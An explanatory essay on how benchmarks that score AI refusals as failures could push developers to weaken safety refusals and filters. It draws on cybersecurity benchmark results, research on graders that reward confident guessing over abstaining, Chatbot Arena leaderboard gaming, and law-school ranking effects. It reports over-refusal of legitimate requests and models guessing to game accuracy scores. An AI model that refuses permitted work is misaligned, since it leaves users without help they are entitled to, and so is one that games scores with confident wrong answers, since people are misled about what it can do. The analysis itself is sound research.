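# How benchmarks that count refusals as failures can push AI developers to remove them

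## What a refusal is and how benchmarks score it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule that turns a system's answers into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, today mostly large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), by giving them all the same tasks. The score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks solved, and a leaderboard ranks the models by it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and noted that benchmarking has historically gone together with maximising capability. Leaderboards bring recognition for technical achievement and encourage competition.

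Developers train some models to decline requests that could help someone do harm, and several developers also run separate filters that block such requests. Benchmarks in biology, medicine and computer security contain many tasks that resemble the requests these safeguards are meant to stop. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that when a model declines such a task, most evaluators record a wrong answer. A working safeguard then lowers the score just as a lack of skill would. Whether this pushes developers to train away or loosen refusals depends partly on what counts as a refusal and on the scoring rule.

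### Refusal, abstention and inability

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines a task for safety or policy reasons. Policy covers more than safety. *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the categories the company's filters use. These include cyberattacks and biological harm, but also help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms.

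In abstention, by contrast, the model declines because it does not know the answer or because the question lacks the information needed to answer it. Inability is a third case, where the model lacks a tool, a file or the skill. Researchers often use one word for all three. *RefusalBench* (2025), despite its name, tests abstention by scoring whether models decline unanswerable questions. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals where the model cannot comply from those where it should not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides refusals further by the reason the model gives: lack of capacity, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the request, or no reason.

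The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence, though. Li and colleagues judge compliance by what a response delivers, because models often say they won't answer and then do, or agree to answer and then don't. "I can't help with that" may also mean either that the model has a rule against answering or that it lacks the ability. Few scoring scripts check more than the wording, which an evaluator must do to separate safety behaviour from skill.

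A needless refusal, also called over-refusal or false refusal, is the refusal of a legitimate request. In a hacking benchmark, the evaluator knows that the target is a practice machine and that attacking it harms no one, but a filter can only use the text of the request, which may ask for a working attack. It is therefore debatable whether refusing such a task is needless. Researchers have built separate tests of whether AI systems refuse the right requests.

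### Model refusals and API refusals

A refusal can come from the model or from the provider's safety filter. In a model refusal, the model writes that it will not do the task, as a result of its training. In an API refusal, the filter blocks the request before the model runs, stops the answer partway through, or withholds it once it is finished. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends requests to a model, and most evaluators use it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses these two terms, while *UniSAFE* (2026) calls them model-level and system-level refusals.

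An API filter can account for nearly all of the refusals in a benchmark run. Wintermute and colleagues gave models routine biology tasks adapted from published research. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 4%. The results don't show whether the model would have refused the blocked tasks. Of the 60% that reached it, the model refused about one in fifteen.

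API refusals are usually easier for evaluators to count than model refusals. When Anthropic's API refuses a request, it returns a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. The response generally includes a category and often has no text. Evaluators have to identify model refusals from the output. *UniSAFE* searches the first 20 characters for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", while Wintermute and colleagues had another language model read the whole record of each run. Developers have to retrain a model to change its refusals, but they may be able to change API refusals with just a new filter setting or an exemption for some customers.

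### Four ways to score a refused task

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Model A refuses 20 of them and solves 75% of the other 80, which is 60 tasks. Model B refuses nothing and solves 65. An evaluator can treat Model A's 20 refusals in four ways.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each refusal as zero | 60 | 65 | B |
| Leave refused tasks out | 75 | 65 | A |
| Run refused tasks again | 60 to 75 | 65 | depends on the reruns |
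| Let a fallback model answer, which solves half | 70 | 65 | A |

Each model's skill is the same throughout the table. Let *r* be the share of tasks refused, *a* the accuracy on the tasks attempted, and *f* the fallback model's accuracy on the refused ones. Zero-scoring gives (1 − *r*)*a*, answered-only scoring gives *a*, and using a fallback gives (1 − *r*)*a* + *rf*. The range for reruns assumes that Model A is as accurate on the recovered tasks as on the rest and gets zero for any it refuses again. Seven recovered tasks would be enough to put it ahead of Model B.

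Some benchmarks score a refusal as zero, and there is a decent case for doing so. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every non-answer as incorrect so that all models face the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by skipping the difficult ones. But evaluators may also score refusals as zero without choosing to. Inspect is a software framework for running evaluations, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the *Fallbacks* page of its documentation, a refused task goes on to scoring by default and typically gets a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". To change this, an evaluator must turn on an option that retries the request, raises an error or calls a fallback model.

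The rule seems least justified when refusing is the right thing to do. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, counts refusals as failures by default, even in the two risk categories where refusing is the safe outcome. The release also includes a second set of scores that counts those refusals as passes.

A benchmark can leave refusals out of the average. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the results of laboratory experiments. Its grader gives −1 to any run without a valid submission, which is worse than the average of zero for random guessing. Under that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 scored −0.329 on the 100 public tasks and came second to last, having refused 56 of them. On the 44 it completed, it averaged 0.491, the best of the thirteen configurations tested. The paper's main analysis uses averages over completed tasks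 and gives the number of scored tasks beside each one.

An answered-only score leaves out the tasks that the model or its filter refused, so the remaining tasks may not represent the full benchmark. Most of the 44 tasks Opus 5.5 answered came from materials science, because it had refused most of the biology and chemistry tasks and all of the medicine tasks. Tu and colleagues checked whether the answered tasks were easier. Other configurations scored 0.023 lower on the tasks Opus 5.5 refused, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. This result is reassuring but not conclusive. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, reports a similar null result but cautions that failing to find a difference does not make the scores comparable across the full benchmark.

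Benchmarks can easily publish scores both with and without refusals. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can simulate an environment in text, keeps refusals in the denominator but also gives scores that exclude them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items, and the older Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. Excluding refusals, their scores are nearly the same, at 44.9% and 44.2%. Counting refusals as zero, the scores work out to about 26% and 16%. Most of that gap comes from the difference in refusal rates, but a reader who saw only the second pair of scores would think the newer model was far more skilled.

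An evaluator can **rerun the prompt**, which helps when the refusal happens only some of the time. If a filter blocks the same text every time, the evaluator gets the same refusal and still needs one of the other rules.

**Fallback.** Another model, usually a weaker one, answers the blocked request. Anthropic offers this as a setting in its API, and the response names the model that answered. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company with its own leaderboard, evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 with the default fallback switched on and reported that fallback models supplied about 4% of the output. The result is a deployed score, which measures what a user gets from the whole product, including its safeguards and any fallback. That may well be the most useful figure for a customer choosing a product, but it is less clear as a measure of one model, because ten of Model A's 70 points belong to another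 model. Only a block by the filter triggers Anthropic's fallback, so a refusal that the model writes itself stands, and the evaluator still has to decide how to score it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how many evaluators had to make this choice at once because of Claude Fable 5.

### Two security benchmarks, two rules

Computer security benchmarks treat refusals very differently, even when they test much the same skill. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Two stages asked the models to write an attack and then to repair one that had failed. Yang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only when the model clearly made no attempt, for example by declining outright or by giving only general safety advice.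 They reran the refused tasks with the same input and did not count the refusals as capability failures.

Yang and colleagues applied the rule in six of 648 runs, or 0.93%. Four refusals came in the writing stage and two in the repair stage. Scoring all six as failures would have changed the pooled success rate by less than one percentage point. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, and the researchers could reasonably conclude that the low scores came from bad attempts and not from safety blocks.

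Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested newer models and instead kept refused runs in the total as failures. They used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles that each require the solver to find a hidden string of text. Each model tried every puzzle three times, normally making 117 runs in all. A run ended at the first sign of refusal, which was either a content-filter signal from the provider or a message that used no tool and contained a phrase expressing apology or inability or referring to policy. They reported the refusal count beside the success rate in the table.

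| Model | Success rate | Refused runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 |

The second column shows that Sol's success rate of 9.4% comes from solving all eleven of the runs it did not refuse, out of 117. Counting only those runs would give it a score of 100%, which is no better as an estimate of skill because it rests on the few runs that got past the safeguards. After the researchers' account had passed a verification check by OpenAI, Sol solved 87.2% of the runs. Kassianik and colleagues warn against attributing the whole increase to verification, because the dates and perhaps the provider's systems also differed, and Luna's score fell over the same interval. Still, scoring refusals as zero had plainly hidden most of what Sol could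 do. They make the same point about Claude Fable 5, whose 0% is not evidence of zero capability because it refused all 117 runs.

Their refusal counts should be read with some care too. GPT-5.5 solved 110 runs, and all seven of its failures were labeled refusals. All seven may have been safety refusals, but the detector also matched phrases of inability, so a run in which the model gave up and said so could have received the same label. Refusal and inability can therefore be confused even in a study that sets out to report refusals separately.

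### From a lower score to a weaker safeguard

None of this shows yet that anybody removes a refusal because of a benchmark. For zero-scoring to have that effect, a chain of four links has to hold:

- The rule lowers the score by enough to notice. In PentestEval it would not have; for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench it decided almost everything.
- The score matters to the developer, whether for sales, prestige or internal targets.
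- The developer responds by cutting refusals. It could also make the model more skilled, add a fallback, or ask evaluators to score refusals differently.
- The refusals it cuts include needed ones.

Whether the incentive is harmful depends on which refusals developers remove. If they removed only needless ones, scoring refusals as zero would help users, because a model that turns away a legitimate biologist has failed to help that biologist. But the score doesn't show which kind were removed. Suppose Model A's developer gets it to attempt all 20 of the tasks it refused, and it solves 15. Its score rises from 60 to 75 whether the change makes it accept only harmless requests or dangerous ones as well.

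## Why zero-scored refusals would reward removing them, in theory

A model that refuses a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *a* of the others scores (1 − *r*)*a* when refusals count as zero. Its developer can raise that score by making the model more accurate or by making it refuse less. If the refusal rate falls from *r* to *r*′, and the newly attempted tasks are as easy for the model as the rest, the score rises by (*r* − *r*′)*a*. Model A in the earlier example refused 20% of its tasks and solved 75% of the others. Cutting its refusals to 8% would add 0.12 × 0.75, or 9 points, raising its score from 60 to 69, above Model B's 65. To gain the same 9 points without changing the refusal rate, the developer would have to raise accuracy on attempted tasks from 75% to about 86%.

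The refused tasks may be harder than the rest. If the model would solve only a share *b* of them, the gain shrinks to (*r* − *r*′)*b*. It can't fall below zero, because a failed attempt and a refusal both score zero. Refusing therefore never raises the score, even when the refusal is correct. Some scoring rules create a stronger incentive to remove refusals. *Science Prediction Universe* deducts a point for a missing answer, while random guessing averages zero, so a model would gain a full point on average by guessing at random instead of refusing.

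Refusals also lower a model's score more as the model improves. Going from 20% refusals to none adds 2 points for a model that solves 10% of the tasks it attempts, and 18 points for one that solves 90%. So the incentive to remove refusals is strongest for developers of the most capable models, which are also the models that could help an attacker most. When two models are close, a few refusals can decide which ranks higher. A model that solves 95% of the tasks it attempts has to refuse fewer than about 5% of tasks to beat a rival that scores 90%.

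This argument assumes that the developer cares about the score and that cutting refusals doesn't change the model's other answers. The incentive does harm only if the change also reduces refusals for real users. That is likely wherever a filter can't distinguish a practice machine from a real one, because a change that allows requests to attack practice machines may well allow requests to attack real ones.

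### The parallel with guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a similar result for abstention. Their test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a finite set of answers is certain to include a right one, at least one answer in the set has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero. A blind guess at a person's birthday is right only about once in 365 times, but it still scores better on average than abstaining. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

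Kalai and colleagues admit that their proof is trivial, but the kind of grading it describes is very common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how a simple method for reducing errors fares under this grading. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers scored the results by plain accuracy and by a rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

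| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Score with errors at −1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

The method lowered all four models' accuracy but improved their scores when errors were penalized. A developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the version that makes more errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens throughout development, because developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Rewards applied directly in training can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers.

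Refusals differ from abstentions in whom they protect. Abstaining protects the user from a false answer, and a test can account for that benefit by penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. A refusal protects third parties, such as the owner of a server that the user wants to break into. The test doesn't account for harm to them, and a right answer endangers them more than a wrong one.

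Penalising errors therefore doesn't fix the problem for refusals, because it makes refusing the better choice only when the model's help would quite likely have failed. With a threshold of 75%, each error loses 3 points. If a model has a 90% chance of writing an attack that works, attempting it scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, compared with zero for refusing. If the chance is 50%, attempting it scores −1 on average, so refusing is better.

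Another difference is that the proof is about the model's best choice, while many refusals come from the provider's filter. Benchmarks can affect a filter only through the people who configure it, so part of the theoretical case depends on how people and companies respond to being measured.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and performativity

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) gives the common wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the number and the process it was meant to monitor. Teaching to the test illustrates both laws, because it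 makes test scores a poorer guide to what pupils know and narrows the pupils' education.

Livan also mentions that UK surgeons reportedly try to avoid the most complex operations because public league tables show their success rates. Patients a surgeon turns away don't count toward that rate, so the league table works like an answered-only score and rewards declining difficult cases. Zero-scoring instead rewards attempting them, so an evaluator who switches from one rule to the other reverses the incentive without removing it.

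Zero-scored refusals seem to fit Campbell's law better than Goodhart's. If every developer removed all refusals, *r* would be zero and the score would equal *a*, making it a better measure of skill than before. All the damage would be to the safeguards. The score would mislead readers mainly while developers were removing refusals, when a jump from 60 to 75 could look like a gain in skill.

Sociologists call this kind of effect performativity, the tendency of a theory or measure to change the world it describes. Michel Callon argued that economic theories help create markets as well as describe them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises Donald MacKenzie's later distinction between weaker and stronger senses of performativity. It is generic when people only use a model, effective when using the model changes what they do, and Barnesian, the strongest sense,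 when those changes make the world more like the model. The standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The formula became true because it shaped how traders behaved.

A benchmark is performative in the generic sense as soon as buyers or developers consult it. It is performative in the effective sense if a developer changes a model's refusals because of the score. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that law schools changed their policies in a similar way in response to rankings. The benchmark would be performative in the Barnesian sense if refusals disappeared from the market and the score became the measure of skill that people had taken it for. The argument here depends only on effective performativity, because safeguards can weaken well before that point.

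Many researchers believe that AI benchmarks have such effects. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and describes benchmarks as performative, because they continuously influence how developers train, fine-tune and apply models. The review is good evidence that the concern is widespread, but it is weaker evidence of how often the effect occurs, because the reviewers deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks.

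### Where the feedback might settle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this kind of feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the model changes the bank's data. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, but using the retrained model changes the outcomes again. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

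One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified numerical version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecaster predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true rate by 0.2 points. The forecaster starts at 50%, sees heads 70% of the time and raises the forecast to 70%. That raises the true rate to 74%. The next revision raises it to 74.8%, and further revisions converge on 75%, where the forecast matches the true rate.

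The stable point is not necessarily the best one. If the forecaster predicted about 83%, the coin would land heads about 77% of the time. The forecast would be too high, but its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it would make the coin more predictable.

Something similar could happen with refusals. Imagine two developers whose models both solve 75% of the tasks they attempt and refuse 20%. With each release, each developer sets its refusal rate at 5 percentage points plus half its rival's previous rate. Refusals fall from 20% to 15%, then to 12.5%, and eventually settle at 10%. Both scores rise from 60 to 67.5, though neither model becomes more skilled or moves ahead of the other. The 5 points represent reasons to refuse that don't depend on the rival, such as legal liability. Without them, refusals would halve with every release and approach zero.

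These numbers are invented, and companies reacting to each other are only loosely like a model retrained on its own effects. Still, the mathematics of retraining suggests why the strength of the reaction matters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, given some technical conditions on how the model's errors are measured. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist when the feedback is strong. But Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that, with suitable adjustments, retraining settles even under strong feedback if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as an item's intrinsic quality. None of these theorems is about refusals, and we can't use them to predict where a real market would stop.

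### Evidence that developers adapt to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site's leaderboard.

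*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only one. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then made one public, which ranked second.

Testing many versions helps because ratings are noisy, and the highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

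LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the advantage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argues that the ratings of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects new votes to remove even that. It also argues that the paper's estimate of a 100-point gain comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. I would give that simulation little weight anyway, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

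The overlapping margins are a weaker objection, because picking the highest of several noisy scores exploits that noise. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that the site's first replies did not address the main issue, the incentive the arrangement gave companies to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can make large gains on one test with no gain on another, though it doesn't show that any company trained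 its models this way.

Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Together with the private testing, this is decent evidence that developers put effort into raising their scores. It is not evidence that they remove refusals, and Singh and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

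Private testing could reduce refusals without anyone deciding to weaken a safeguard. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model that refuse 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of a benchmark's tasks, and each version gets 75% of the tasks it attempts right. If refusals score zero, the results range from about 71 points for the version that refuses least to about 56 for the one that refuses most. A developer who picks the top scorer therefore picks the version with the fewest refusals, perhaps without looking at them.

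Rivals might then copy the winner. Livan simulated 200 agents who could choose among 1,000 actions and tried to climb a ranking. When they mostly copied agents ranked above them, the top ten soon settled on the same action, and the ranking reflected skill less well. The agents had no memory and followed two simple rules, so the simulation at most illustrates how one developer's choice could spread.

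### When the pressure would be weak

The formula shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. If few test items trigger refusals, as in PentestEval, removing every refusal gains little, because it adds at most *rb* to the score. The gain is even smaller when the test is only one part of a broad index. If security tasks make up 5% of an index and a model refuses 40% of them, removing all those refusals adds at most 2 points.

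The pressure is also weak if buyers ignore the score. A bank that tests models on its own work has little reason to care about a public hacking benchmark. Developers may still want a high rank for prestige or recruiting, so some incentive could remain.

Refusals may also count in the developer's favour elsewhere, such as in a separate safety test, a contract or court. Suppose the developer values each solved task at 1 and loses *c* whenever the model complies with a dangerous request. If a share *q* of the refused tasks represent dangerous requests, removing the refusals benefits the developer only when *b* is greater than *cq*. With *b* at 75% and *q* at 30%, the developer does better to keep the refusals if *c* is above 2.5. A developer who can tell which refusals are needless would do better still by removing only those, since *q* is close to zero for them.

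Finally, the developer may be able to recover the points lost to refusals without changing what ordinary users can do. It can add a fallback model, or exempt evaluators it has vetted, as OpenAI seems to have done for the researchers who ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench. An exemption lets the developer show the model's skill while keeping the filter for everyone else.

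## What rankings did to law schools and universities

Benchmarks that score refusals as zero give AI developers a reason to remove them, but the scoring rule alone doesn't show how strongly organisations respond to scores. Some of the best evidence on that comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked since 1990. Researchers use the term "reactivity" when people and organisations change their behaviour because someone measures them.

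The ranking formula includes the median admission-test score of each entering class, so a school can lose points by admitting a promising applicant with a low score. A developer similarly loses points when its model correctly refuses a dangerous task on a benchmark that counts refusals as failures. Both decisions may be good, but readers of the ranking see only the lower score.

### Interviews at more than 50 law schools

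The sociologists Espeland and Sauder did the main fieldwork. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes 135 in-depth interviews from that project with deans, admissions officers, career services directors and faculty at more than 50 schools. Espeland and Sauder also used observation and the schools' admissions and ranking statistics. They set out their theory in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*. By the time of their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, they had more than 200 interviews.

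Interviews like these are good evidence of why administrators acted as they did, but weaker evidence of how much changed. U.S. News ranked every accredited law school, so there was no unranked group to compare them with.

In the version of the ranking they studied, reputation made up 40% of a school's score, based on separate surveys of law faculty and practitioners. Selectivity, which covered test scores, undergraduate grades and the share of applicants admitted, made up 25%. Job placement and bar exam results made up 20%, and resources such as spending per student 15%. U.S. News gave the top school 100 and every other school a percentage of the top school's points. If Yale had 22 points and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's score was 47.3. The magazine ranked the top 50 schools individually and divided the other 130 or so into three tiers.

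### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

Espeland and Sauder explain the schools' reactions by two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that helps to make itself true. Suppose a tiny change in score moves a school from the second tier to the third. Strong applicants go elsewhere, the median test score of the next class falls, and the school then looks as though it belongs in the third tier. An administrator whose school had dropped in this way described it to the researchers as "a vicious cycle".

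Rankings can also affect later rankings through the reputation surveys, because the people who fill them in have seen the previous ranking. Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, call this an echo effect. They show mathematically that a score made up of an echoing part and an independent part drifts towards the independent part. If half of a school's score repeats last year's total and the other half stays at 60, a school that starts at 80 goes to 70, then 65, then 62.5, and ends up close to 60. The echoing half slows the change but adds no information. They found that several factors were partly echoes, but none was a complete echo.

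Because past rankings influence later ones, a school can keep some of the benefit of a trick after it stops using it. In one example, a school admits a smaller class to raise its median test score from 160 to 164, and moves up the ranking. The next year it returns to the old class size, but it keeps part of the gain because the higher rank has attracted better applicants.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A ranking places a school that trains legal scholars and a school that teaches working adults in the evening on one scale, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each quality. U.S. News gave the number of volumes in the library 0.75% of the total, and critics of the ranking pointed out that nothing about legal education implies that figure.

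A single scale also makes small differences look important. Sauder and Lancaster estimated the schools' underlying scores and found them bunched in the middle, roughly in a bell curve. U.S. News gave exact ranks to schools with nearly equal scores, and about 68% of the top 50 changed rank from one year to the next. Sauder and Lancaster regard most of this movement as statistical noise.

Scoring refusals as zero is a small case of commensuration, which means measuring different things in the same unit. A model loses the same point whether it refuses for safety reasons or lacks the skill to answer.

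### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder describe three kinds of effects: schools moved resources, redefined jobs and gamed the numbers. Deans reported spending dramatically more on marketing, including expensive brochures for the people who fill in the reputation survey. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose test scores would raise the median.

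The rankings also changed people's jobs. Career services staff had advised students about careers, but now they concentrated on getting the employment figures as high as possible. Espeland (2016) reports in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* that nearly every administrator interviewed said the rankings had increased the demand for record keeping and statistics. She calls the schools' method reverse engineering. The schools broke the ranking into its components, picked out the ones they could control, and worked backwards from the number they wanted.

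The median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which runs from 120 to 180, was one of those components. In a class of nine students with scores of 155, 158, 160, 161, 162, 163, 164, 166 and 170, the median is the fifth score, 162. If the school admits a promising applicant with 150 instead of the student with 163, the median drops to 161. If that applicant replaces the student with 161, the median stays at 162. An applicant just below the median therefore helps the school's median no more than one far below it, and the school must offset each low scorer who displaces someone from the upper half with another high scorer. Schools can use merit scholarships to attract those high scorers.

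This hurts diversity, because Black and Hispanic applicants have lower average LSAT scores than white applicants. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Diversity* (2009) examines where applicants choose to go, whom schools admit, and how much schools differ from each other, according to the part of its introduction reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Rankings and Diversity* (2010). Schools have a reason to become more alike, since one founded to serve local students or working adults loses points for pursuing that mission and can gain them by imitating its competitors. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, lists reduced diversity among the harms described in *Engines of Anxiety*, along with gaming and apathy about ethics. The interviews provide better evidence of the pressure on admissions staff than of how many applicants lost a place because of it.

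Administrators had reason to care about median LSAT scores. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 study by Klein and Hamilton, who found that the median alone could account for 90% of the differences in rank among schools. Raising the median alone wouldn't necessarily have moved a school up nearly as far as that figure suggests, because schools with high medians also tend to have strong reputations and plenty of money, which the formula counts separately.

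The third effect is gaming, which means improving a number without improving what it stands for. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several examples. Schools encouraged unqualified people to apply so that rejecting them would make the school look more selective. They kept the first-year class small and accepted transfer students in the second year, when test scores no longer counted. They also gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs until the employment figures had been collected. Espeland adds that some schools paid law firms to hire graduates, and that it was common to count any job, however menial, as a placement.

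Some of this became harder after the recession that began in late 2007, when unemployed graduates sued schools over their glowing job statistics and members of Congress threatened to regulate the schools. U.S. News and the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, then began to require more detail, such as whether a job was part-time, needed a law degree or was at the graduate's own school. U.S. News also stopped publishing all the weights behind the placement figure, to make the figure harder for schools to reverse-engineer.

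Espeland expects gaming when a measure is public, carries rewards or penalties, and is far from the goal it stands for, or when the goal is very hard to reach. She expects less of it when the people being measured think the measure is legitimate, have time to improve, and get credit for effort. On almost all of these points, the law school ranking encouraged gaming. It came out every year, although a reputation can take many years to improve, and its critics thought it was badly made.

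### How large the effects were

Sauder and Lancaster tested the effects with admissions data from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a famous name or a good location. They also controlled for year and school size, and matched each year's applicants with the ranking they would have seen when they applied.

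| Outcome | Change for each place gained in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Number of applications | up by about 19 |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more | up by 0.13 percentage points |
| Share of applicants the school accepts | down by 0.20 points |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrol | up by 0.18 points |
| In-state tuition | no significant change |

These effects are real but not huge. A school that climbed ten places could expect about 190 more applications and a 1.3-point increase in its share of high-scoring applicants. Schools in the top 50 received 177 more applications than comparable schools in the bottom tier, but the second, third and fourth tiers did not differ significantly from one another. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a new dean whose fundraising and hiring improved the ranking and also attracted applicants.

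The vicious cycle looks weaker in the figures than in the interviews. Sauder and Lancaster found that each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by about half a place. Their two estimates together imply that a school that fell ten places would lose 1.3 points of high-scoring applicants, which would lower its rank by roughly another 0.6 of a place. The next round would lower it by about 0.04, so the cycle would fade almost immediately. This calculation covers only the effect through applicants, though, and the reputation surveys could add to it.

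Their example of a real school isn't very persuasive either. The University of Akron moved up from the fourth tier to the third in 2000, and its applications rose by 8% the next year, from 1,062 to 1,150. But applications to schools that stayed in the fourth tier rose by 5%, so the higher ranking explains at most about 35 of Akron's 88 extra applications.

Researchers disagree about whether rankings influence the reputation surveys. In 2001 Richard Schmalbeck found that reputations were durable and that a fall in rank didn't lower a school's reputation score the next year. Stake and Alexeev, using data bought from U.S. News, found that the ranking did influence the academics and lawyers who answered the surveys, particularly at lower-ranked schools. They also found that it influenced applicants, and perhaps tuition outside the top 40. They found no evidence that it influenced employers, as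 measured by graduates' salaries and the share who found work.

Studies of undergraduate colleges found similar effects. James Monks and Ronald Ehrenberg found in 1999 that when a selective private college fell in the U.S. News ranking, it accepted more of its applicants, fewer of them enrolled, and the entering class had lower test scores. The colleges kept their published tuition the same but quietly offered more generous grants. Nicholas Bowman and Michael Bastedo found in 2009 that colleges gained most when they moved onto the front page of the ranking, where U.S. News printed the top tier. Moving a place or two within that tier generally mattered less.

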